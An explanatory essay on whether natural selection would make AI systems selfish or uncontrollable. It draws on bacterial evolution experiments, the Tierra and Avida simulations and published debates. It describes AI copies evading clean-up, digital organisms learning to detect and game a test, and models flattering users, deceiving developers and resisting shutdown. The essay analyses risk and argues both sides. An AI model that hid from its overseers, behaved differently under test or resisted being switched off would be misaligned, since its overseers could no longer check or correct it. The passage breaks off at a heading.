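The experiment shows that improvement can continue indefinitely without running away. AI research might likewise keep finding improvements forever, with each one taking longer than the last. But the experiment doesn't show that this will happen, because a better AI model may well be better at finding the next improvement, while a bacterium that digests sugar faster is no better at producing the next helpful mutation.

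The closest thing to a research loop in the flasks is a change in the mutation rate. Some populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which gave natural selection more variants to act on, and their fitness rose faster. This sped up evolution itself but did not start a runaway loop.

One population also made a sudden jump. The flasks contain citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Mauger reports that after about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to eat it, and the population grew so much that the liquid became visibly cloudier. At 60,000 generations, none of the other 11 populations could eat citrate. The jump was not foreseeable from the smooth trend before it, and AI progress could also jump unexpectedly if a new method let systems use a resource that earlier ones couldn't.

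Fitness in these experiments is relative. *The stagnation paradox* points out that fitter bacteria don't necessarily grow better alone, and that the evolved populations produce fewer, though larger, cells than their ancestor when each has its own flask. Similarly, an AI model might win more customers from its rivals without getting any more work done for those customers.

The choice of measure matters too. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated the bacteria's advantage per day of growth instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the 12 populations changed at almost every time point, and so did the overall winner. If the same is true of AI benchmarks, they may be more reliable for showing that models are improving than for showing which one is ahead.

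### Copying errors and Eigen's threshold

A high mutation rate can speed up evolution, but too many mutations destroy the adaptations selection has produced. In the 1970s, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how high the rate can go before this happens.

Suppose a genome has L letters, and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, which is very close to e^(−uL) when u is small. If the fittest type makes σ (sigma) times as many copies as its competitors, it makes σ × e^(−uL) perfect copies for every copy that they make. This number has to be above 1 for the fittest type to hold its place, which gives Eigen's error threshold:

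u × L < ln σ

For example, a genome of 10,000 letters that copies itself twice as fast as its competitors survives only if u × L, the average number of errors per copy, is below the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. With one error per 20,000 letters, u × L is 0.5 and about 61% of the copies are perfect. The genome then makes 2 × 0.61, or about 1.21, perfect copies for each copy its competitors make, so it survives. With one error per 10,000 letters, u × L is 1 and only 37% of the copies are perfect. The genome then makes only 0.74 perfect copies for each copy its competitors make, and it disappears among its own faulty descendants, even though nothing else copies itself as fast.

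Computers barely face this problem. A program that copies a file can calculate a short code, or checksum, from both versions and send the file again if the codes differ. Errors that escape this check are extremely rare. *E. coli* makes about one error per 4 billion letters, according to the mutation rate Gibson and colleagues use. A 100-gigabyte model copied at that rate would contain about 100 errors, since a genetic letter holds two bits. Even these might do little damage, because neural networks can usually tolerate small changes in their weights. Many mutations in real genomes are also harmless, although Eigen's simplest model assumes that any error removes the whole advantage.

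Because checksums can catch copying errors, the error threshold puts practically no limit on the size of an AI program that copies itself. But checksums can't prevent model collapse, in which errors build up as new models learn from older models' output instead of copying their weights.

### Human brains and human culture

People who expect runaway progress in AI often point to our own species. Our ancestors' brains grew from around 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about three million years. Chimpanzees' brains stayed about a third the size that ours are today, and their survival in the wild now depends on what people do.

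Researchers disagree about what drove this growth, and several of the proposed causes are feedback loops. Under the social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, people needed larger brains to keep track of allies and rivals, and intelligence became more useful as rivals became cleverer. Others think the difficulty of finding and preparing food mattered most. A third group emphasises culture, arguing that larger brains let people learn more skills, and that these skills provided more food to support still larger brains.

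The evidence doesn't clearly favour one cause of large human brains. DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. In a 2018 mathematical model by Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner, about 60% of the challenges behind human brain size came from the environment, 30% from cooperation and 10% from competition between groups. But a comparison of living primates can't show what happened to one extinct line, and the model's percentages depend on its assumptions about how brains turn energy into skill.

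Brains couldn't keep growing forever. An adult's brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its energy at rest, and a larger head may make birth more dangerous. People had brains about as large as ours at least 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and nearly all of science is less than 500 years old. The biggest gains in human abilities therefore came long after brains had stopped growing, as people passed on what they had learned and others added to it.

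Culture also created a loop through population. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which means it grew faster than exponentially. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to historical population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

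The growth rate instead peaked within the decade, at about 2% a year, and has since roughly halved. The loop stopped because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and more educated and got access to contraception, not because of hunger. The curve had fitted past data well, but it didn't include a term for that choice.

Human history shows that a blind process can produce general intelligence, and that a species' abilities can grow enormously with little change in its brains. AI's abilities might also grow while the models themselves stay fixed, if the models share tools and notes. The AI population could also grow much faster than ours. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI could do the work, a company could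 run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other tasks, though these researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

However, human history can't show that each step towards higher intelligence makes the next one easier, because no person has ever redesigned their own brain and then used the better brain to redesign it again. The closest match in AI also depends on what drove human brain growth. If competition did, the match would be a contest among AI systems, but if culture did, it would be a growing store of useful data. Today's models have already absorbed much of human culture from their training data, so they can't get that large gain a second time.

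### Organisms and AI systems compared

The table compares living things with AI systems as they were in 2026. The figures for *E. coli* come from Gibson and colleagues, and the times for AI are rough.

| | Organisms | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is inherited | Genes, and in some species learned behaviour | All the weights when a program copies a model; code, data and methods when a developer builds a successor |
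| Copying accuracy | About one error per 4 billion letters in *E. coli* | Practically perfect for files; a newly trained successor is not a copy |
| Source of variation | Mutations and the mixing of genes | Deliberate changes by people and AI tools, new data, random choices in training, saved notes |
| Generation time | 20 minutes in the laboratory and about 15 hours in the wild for *E. coli*; 25–30 years for people | Minutes to hours for a copy; months for a new model |
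| Energy supply | Food or sunlight that the organism gets for itself | Electricity from grids that people run |
| Repair | Cells fix their DNA and replace their own parts | Technicians replace hardware; software restores damaged files from backups |
| Who selects | Mostly nobody: survival and reproduction decide, except where people breed plants and animals | Mostly developers and customers |

AI systems are easier to copy than organisms, but organisms are better at getting energy and repairing themselves. Today's AI development is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, because people choose which models to keep and build on. A breeder can produce rapid change, but can also stop it by refusing to breed from an animal. People would have less of this control over programs that copied themselves without permission.

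### Does AI have its own genes, culture and cooperation?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues match three kinds of AI self-improvement with three processes that people think made humans more intelligent:

- Genetic evolution corresponds to changes in an AI system's code, design and hardware.
- Cultural evolution corresponds to the reuse of what AI systems produce, such as tools, proofs, notes and training data.
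- Cooperative evolution corresponds to division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources to do the same work, and the group can spend what it saves on growing and specialising further.

Their example of cooperation is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, no matter how many physics books he owned.

The genetic comparison is useful but loose. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can quickly make precise changes to their own code, which people can't do to their genes, so this route could matter more for AI than it has for humans. But this ability also makes the process less like evolution. A programmer or an AI agent can find a slow piece of code, change it to make it faster and test it before anyone uses it. Mutations happen without a purpose, and they are tested by whether the organism survives.

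A model's weights also have no good human counterpart. They result from learning, like the connections in an educated adult's brain, but a computer can copy them as exactly as a cell copies genes. Children don't inherit their parents' education. If a company spends months training a model in chemistry, it can start a million copies with the same knowledge the day training ends. This is probably the strongest reason to think AI could spread new abilities faster than people ever have.

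The cultural comparison fits better. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman skill at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its underlying design stayed fixed while it learned from the results of its own searches. However, the rules of a game always determine who has won. Most of culture has no such test, so a bad idea can survive for centuries.

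Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility of an "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge that predated Newton, and think it highly improbable that it could work out general relativity. If they are right, AI may be good at combining human concepts but poor at creating new ones, so its cultural evolution would slow when it ran out of ideas to combine. But this is a thought experiment, and nobody has trained such a model at full scale. It also sets a very high standard, since people needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein.

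The cooperative comparison has the weakest support so far. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial. A company may tell one copy of a model to act as a programmer and another to act as a reviewer, but both have the same abilities and blind spots. The benefit of using several copies is mostly speed, because they can work at the same time. A hospital gains more than speed from having both surgeons and pharmacists, because neither can do the other's job.

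The mapping is most useful as a list of places to look for feedback. It contains no growth rates. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how much recursive self-improvement will contribute to superintelligence, and they suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas that could predict from early data when a loop would level off. Researchers would have to fit these formulas to AI systems, because the human versions of these processes ran at completely different speeds.

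### Can the history of life predict how AI will turn out?

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that evolution would shape independent, self-upgrading machines just as it shapes living things.

The history of life is so varied that one can find a precedent in it for almost any outcome of AI. The article forecasts that AI will advance bit by bit, because trees and mammals needed many separate abilities that took a long time to evolve. This is reasonable, but the Great Oxidation and the citrate-eating bacteria suggest a long quiet period followed by a sudden change. It also offers the hope that people might keep a place in a world of advanced machines, since bacteria survived the arrival of animals, but it notes that many of the animals that appeared more than 500 million years ago died out without descendants.

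The article's argument about competition is stronger because it describes a mechanism. In its example, AI runs two countries where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country spends heavily on its people's pleasure. The other spends more on resources and technology, becomes more powerful and might take over the first. We can check whether the conditions for this exist, such as whether the countries really compete and whether any agreement limits them. That requires evidence about AI and politics, which we can't get from studying bacteria.

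Biology is least useful for predicting speed. The doubling time of *E. coli* differs about 45-fold between a laboratory flask and the wild, even though the bacteria are the same species with nearly the same genes. If a growth rate measured in one environment predicts growth in another so poorly, we can't use biological growth rates to predict how fast AI would improve or spread. Researchers have to measure AI's own reproduction number, the length of each turn of the loop and the supplies the loop uses up.

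## Would natural selection among AI systems make them selfish?

Natural selection can act on anything that varies and passes on its traits, even if it has no genes and isn't alive. AI companies copy, modify and replace their systems all the time. In nature, selection has produced cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their chicks, and lions that kill the cubs of rival males. Some researchers expect it to shape AI in a similar way, so that the most common systems will be those that keep themselves running and spread at people's expense.

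"Selfish" here describes what a system does, not what it feels or intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls any trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. The definition is so broad that a helpful and obedient system could meet it, which makes the claim that AI will become selfish easier to defend but less alarming.

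### Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble the ones they came from.
- Differences in reproduction: individuals with some traits leave more successors than others.

AI systems vary because companies train different models and users give copies of the same model different instructions, tools and notes. They inherit traits from earlier models, either as exact copies or as successors built with those models' data and code. Some spread more than others because companies run more copies of popular models, imitate their rivals' successes and withdraw models that few people use.

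AI development therefore meets all three conditions, but not very well. Exact copies inherit everything and hardly vary. A newly trained successor may differ a great deal from its predecessor, but it inherits only part of what made the predecessor successful.

Researchers disagree about whether evolution requires unaided reproduction. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) argues that computers can't evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate without human intervention and keep getting better at it. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the copying, so they apply equally to wild animals, farm animals and chatbots.

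The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how selection changes a trait:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. Δz is how much the trait changes between an individual and its successors, and E(w × Δz) is the average of that change, weighted by the number of successors.

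Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to switch off. Each of these leaves 1.2 successors on average, and each of the others leaves 1. The covariance is 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so selection raises their share by about 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. But if developers remove the trait from a tenth of the successors that would have inherited it, the share falls to 49.1% instead. If they do this every generation, the share eventually settles at 40%. To get rid of the trait, they would have to remove it from at least one in six of those successors each generation. So even if selection favours a harmful trait, developers can outweigh it, provided they can detect the trait and want to remove it.

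### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make the most influential AI systems selfish even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones. His reasons are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

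In the scenario he describes, companies hand more and more decisions to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and more efficient than people. At first, staff check the agents' work. After months or years without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and companies that keep them fall behind. Companies then give agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other agents.

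An agent with looser rules has an advantage in such a market. Hendrycks compares agents that must never break the law with agents that must only avoid getting caught. The looser agent can do everything the stricter one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it may earn slightly more, and other companies will copy it.

Selection could also favour systems that are hard to remove. A company can more easily drop a system with a simple off switch than an equally good one built into its daily operations. Systems that only appear useful may also spread. When people rate a model's answers, they reward what they believe to be true, so a model that could correct their mistakes may get higher ratings by repeating them.

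Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, mostly among relatives or between animals that can return a favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems that surpassed us at everything would gain little from our help, and their closest relatives would be other AI systems.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody can read the reasons for a move in AlphaZero's network in the same way. Language models have also acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor noticed before release. This history shows that companies will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they will give up obedience. Customers can use a program they don't understand, but a program that ignores their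 instructions is of little use to them.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That would require systems that modify and copy themselves automatically. If a company replaced its main model every six months, it would go through only 160 generations in 80 years.

### Evolvable AI and the problem of imperfect control

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

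They distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems evolve in an open environment and selection favors whatever spreads best. A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the best one is a breeder. Programs that copied themselves across the internet, with small differences between copies, would form an ecosystem.

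Evolvable AI wouldn't have to be very intelligent to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple but manipulates the mammals it infects. The three researchers think the point at which AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a more critical milestone than human-level intelligence. Boudry, one of their main critics, agrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

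An evolvable AI system could borrow code from elsewhere, as well as pass on what it had learned and change its own code on purpose. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possibility from the paper, in which a language model predicts what it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code that provides it. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

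The three researchers warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape that control. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading without permission, and ten of them happen to have a change that hides them from defenders. If each clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies, two clean-ups leave about one ordinary copy and all ten hidden ones. When the survivors multiply, nearly all their descendants inherit the change that hides them.

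But if none of the million copies had carried the disguise, the same two clean-ups would have nearly wiped out the program. Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because any one virus is very unlikely to already resist all of them. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it shrinks the population faster than resistant variants arise.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that people keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. This is no longer possible for models with public weights, since anyone may have kept a copy. People could still control future models, or the large data centers that the most capable models need.

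### What happened in Tierra and Avida

The warning draws partly on decades of experiments in which computer programs evolved. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces these back to Darwin, a program that Bell Labs created in 1961. It explains that in a typical evolutionary algorithm, a central program scores the candidates at set times and copies the best ones. Self-replicating programs evolve without this central scoring. Those that survive longer tend to copy themselves more often, and the whole population can go extinct.

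The biologist Thomas Ray built the best-known world of this second kind, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote one 80-instruction program that measured its own length, requested an empty block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra occasionally changed an instruction at random, during copying or while a program was in memory. When memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that had produced errors.

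Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code but could run a neighbouring program's, and they spread quickly because they were so short. Ray called them parasites. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts then evolved resistance, and that cheats evolved too. Nobody had written these strategies, and the programs could not want anything, so Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish intentions.

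But Ray had built a world in which this could happen. He designed its instructions so that randomly altered programs would often still work, and he let programs run one another's code. On an ordinary computer, a random change usually breaks a program, and the operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) notes that experiments with Tierra and Avida typically start from hand-written replicating programs. Such experiments show how replicators evolve, but not how an ordinary program could become one.

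Avida gives each program its own virtual processor. According to *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, the programs compete for memory and processing time in an environment that the user defines, and the fastest replicator under those conditions comes to dominate. Researchers can reward a program with extra processing time for solving logic problems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, who also began the *E. coli* experiment, and his colleagues offered such rewards to 50 populations. In 23 of them, programs evolved that could do the hardest task, checking whether two numbers matched at each digit. When the researchers rewarded only that task, no population managed it, so the complexity that evolved depended heavily on the rewards people had set for simpler tasks.

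*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* adds that even in Avida, the model's rules carry out most of the replication.

The most worrying result for AI safety came from an attempt to limit evolution. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, recounts that the programs evolved to recognise the test by its inputs and not copy themselves during it. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that sped up only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in their normal environment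 and deleting any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

### Is AI more like a domesticated animal?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this very broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

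Dogs also meet the conditions. They vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. But breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

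They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree, judged by how closely something resembles the clearest cases. In those cases, small random changes build up over many generations, offspring inherit from only one or two parents, and nobody plans the result. AI differs on all these points, because engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from many earlier systems. Most computer viruses also fall short because, although they reproduce at different rates, they have no source of mutations.

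Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being good at killing.

Market competition doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case about nuclear power. But they point out that engineers understand how planes and reactors fail, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Plane crashes are also hard to hide, while a company may never learn that its AI system has misled it.

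A clever AI system might hide its selfishness to pass its developers' tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved. Ofria's programs are a good reason to doubt this reply, because they had no aims to hide, yet selection still produced programs that behaved differently during the test. However, unlike AI companies' models, those programs went through many generations of small random changes.

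Both sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of AI systems' reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare this loss of control to domestic animals going feral. They expect that AI systems competing for survival over many generations without human supervision would seek dominance and resist being switched off.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered the PNAS paper in May 2026, first in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the article, he noted that the paper's distinction between breeders and ecosystems is much like his own between domestication and blind evolution. In the letter, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the paper overstated how close it is.

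*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty. It cites the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the principle refers to cost-effective measures, it supports cheap precautions, such as testing whether agents can copy themselves, more clearly than it supports absolute control over all copying, which could be very expensive.

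They also cite the experiments in which AI programs copied themselves and broke into computers. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but argue that it could allow a transition to an ecosystem scenario. This is a fair reading, though Palisade Research had made its target computers easy to break into. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to keep spreading despite attempts to remove them, and differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

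The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing and how safe breeding is. Neither side has measured how close today's systems are to evolving on their own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system around it for the ability to evolve.

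### When does selection leave human hands?

Market competition takes some control away from each company without giving it to AI. A company may want to keep human checks on its agents but drop them because its rivals have. People still make every decision, but the result may be one that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this possibility but expect customers and regulators to keep selecting against dangerous traits. Such selection is most likely when the harm falls on the customer. If an agent earns its owner money by deceiving other people, the owner may have no wish to replace it, and only the law would select against it.

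A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can then modify it, and versions spread if enough people want them, including versions with the safety training removed. These versions are still domesticated in the sense that people choose them, but no single breeder can change how the whole population evolves.

Boudry and Friederich think that when developers copy improvements from one another, lineages mix and natural selection weakens. The PNAS paper compares borrowed code to the genes that bacteria exchange, which help them adapt faster. Both can be right, because sharing makes a trait less likely to build up slowly in one lineage but lets a trait that already works spread much more quickly.

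People can still control selection when agents modify other agents, because people can set the tests, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Control would pass to the agents if they could change those tests or decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich point out that even this wouldn't be blind evolution, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. But this planning would protect people only if the plans took people into account. Several AI systems could also each plan carefully and still end up in a race that none of them had planned, as companies do now.

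People would have the least control over programs that spread without permission, because selection would then depend on which programs survived. Inherited notes, like those in Anthropic's tests, could give such programs a simple form of heritable variation, but nobody has shown that a population of them can sustain itself on the open internet.

### Could breeding for usefulness go wrong?

Müller and colleagues think people could lose control of AI even in a breeder scenario. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, but AI companies select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape human control. As models get better at planning and at understanding people, they may also get better at deceiving their developers, even if no developer selects for deception.

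Müller and colleagues also argue that developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, as a farmer judges a cow, instead of by understanding how they work. This makes rare failures very hard to find. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if people use the model ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

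Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have always worked this way. People bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and sometimes got poisonous potatoes. Their ignorance made accidents more likely, but it didn't make selection blind or the potatoes selfish. This is a good answer to the claim that selfishness will evolve by default. It is less reassuring about accidents, because an AI system, unlike a potato, may be able to recognise when it is being tested.

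OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how selection for apparent usefulness can go wrong, and how people can correct it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The flattery was easy to see, but a model that misled people more subtly might have kept its good ratings.

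Dependence may be harder to select against because users often welcome it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored paying customers' access to the old model within days. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o running without any plotting by the model, much as Hendrycks had predicted for systems that people come to rely on. The attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI still controlled the decision and removed the model from ChatGPT in early 2026.

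Breeding for usefulness can therefore favour some traits that are selfish in the broad sense, especially flattering users and encouraging them to depend on the system. There is much less evidence that it favours a drive to survive or dominate. Such a drive would have to help a system spread, and developers would have to keep missing it or have reasons to leave it alone.

### Could humans and AI evolve as one unit?

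Hendrycks and the PNAS paper mostly treat AI systems as possible competitors to humans. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Paul Rainey considers whether humans and AI could instead become parts of a single evolving unit.

This has happened several times in the history of life. Two ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells that make up our bodies, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. In each case, parts that had reproduced separately began to reproduce together, and selection started to act on the whole. Rainey's case is unusual because AI starts out as a tool people make, not as an independent organism that joins them.

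To evolve, combinations of humans and AI would need to vary, reproduce and pass on their organization as a whole, just as anything else that evolves must, explains the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* Rainey's 2023 article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this could begin with AI devices that parents pass on to their children. If some pairings of person and device led to more surviving children than others, and those children inherited both the genes and the device, selection could act on the pair.

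Today's AI doesn't meet these conditions. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbots, and companies replace their models many times within one human generation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) identifies early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in AI's influence on them. But dependence alone doesn't make people and AI a new kind of organism, since people also depend on electricity and haven't formed one with the power grid.

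If such a transition did happen, AI would have less to gain from harming people, because the two could reproduce only together. Some conflict could remain, as it does between plants and their mitochondria, the descendants of one of the microbes that merged. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds and not through pollen, and in some plants they carry genes that stop pollen from forming. They have also lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside a cell. People could likewise survive as part of a larger unit but have very little control over it.

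## Would self-sufficient machines make the Earth unlivable for humans?

Natural selection could also harm people by gradually changing the planet to suit machines, even if no AI system became selfish. The researcher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, think this would eventually kill every human. They call the process substrate-needs convergence (a substrate is the physical material that a mind or program runs on). According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary of the thesis, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem could not be compatible with biological life, even in principle.

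If Landry and Ellen are right, giving AI good goals would only delay extinction. But they have made their case mostly on internet forums, and it has had little peer review.

### The argument in five steps

Will Petillo breaks the thesis into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit. In shorter form, the argument is:

1. Machines become self-sufficient, so they can make and repair everything they need without people.
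2. Their parts affect the surroundings in more ways than any controller can sense, model and correct.
3. Some of these effects help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common.
4. Machine parts need conditions that people can't survive.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards those conditions until people die out.

Suppose a self-sufficient system runs 1,000 slightly different chip factories. One of them leaks a vapour that kills the plants around it. With less pollen in the air, the factory's filters last longer, so it makes more chips. If the system models its next factories on the most productive one, they will leak too, even though killing plants was never a goal.

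In Landry and Ellen's argument, an AI could be dangerous without wanting power, because the danger comes from selection outside the AI, which favours whatever its parts happen to need. The more familiar worry is that an AI would plan to gain power because power helps with almost any goal. Ellen compares the effect of selection to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths that their descendants came to use for gliding and then for flying, without any of them planning to fly.

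Petillo argues only that the conclusion is plausible, and takes no position on whether it is true. Ellen writes that extinction would necessarily follow.

### What counts as fully autonomous AI?

Ellen's argument is about "fully autonomous AI". He calls it artificial because it is made of hard, standardised parts with a different chemistry from living bodies, and intelligent because it keeps taking in new code from the world and computing further code from it. He calls it fully autonomous because the code it learns keeps it in existence, even without humans or other organic life.

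Today's neural networks don't fit this definition, because they stop learning after training and depend on people for power and repairs. Ellen thinks these static networks do harm too, but he treats that as a separate subject. His definition is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI, but his also requires the system to keep learning.

Ellen counts any stable arrangement inside the hardware as "code", including the exact layout of a circuit or sensor. Parts wear out, so the system has to keep making new ones, and no two are exactly alike. He therefore treats even a single worldwide AI as a changing population of parts.

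But a population of parts doesn't automatically evolve. A factory makes pumps from a design, so an accidental change in one pump reaches the next generation only if something copies it into the design. The system in the factory example did this when it copied its most productive factory, including the leak. A system that built only from fixed, tested designs would pass on far fewer accidental changes, but it would also adapt more slowly.

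### Can selection act on more than a controller can correct?

Petillo and Ellen agree that the thesis depends most on its claim about control. In Petillo's version, an AI trying to preserve its original goals would need more control than any system could have.

Ellen divides control into five tasks: detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating what will follow, comparing that with the desired result, and correcting the difference. Each task leaves something out, because sensors miss things, models simplify and corrections arrive late. These losses multiply, so if each task dealt properly with 99% of the relevant effects, all five together would deal with about 95%. Selection doesn't have these limits, because an effect can help a part survive without being detected. In the example, the leak makes the filters last longer whether or not a sensor detects it.

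Ellen doubts that more intelligence would close this gap, since a more intelligent system has more parts to keep track of. Doubling the number of parts from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from about 500,000 to about 2 million, and the number of larger groups grows even faster.

Petillo explains the problem with two examples from physics. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but the pressure is easy to predict because the molecules' movements average out. When three bodies orbit one another, however, small errors in measuring their positions grow until forecasts of their paths are useless. An AI that reshaped the whole world might have the same trouble predicting the effects of its actions.

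But a controller can often succeed without predicting much. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting when someone will open a window, because it measures the temperature and responds. Suppose that each year machines push some condition one unit further from what people need, and a controller removes a tenth of the total deviation. The deviation then levels off at about 10 units. People would survive if they could tolerate 10 units and the controller stayed equally effective as the industry grew.

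We can't determine whether those two conditions would hold by counting effects, as Ellen does, because most effects are harmless and a controller could ignore them. The controller would have to keep the reproduction number of each dangerous variant below 1 by removing copies faster than the system made them. Ellen gives good reasons to think that control would always be incomplete, but only asserts that incomplete control must eventually fail.

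### The missing proof

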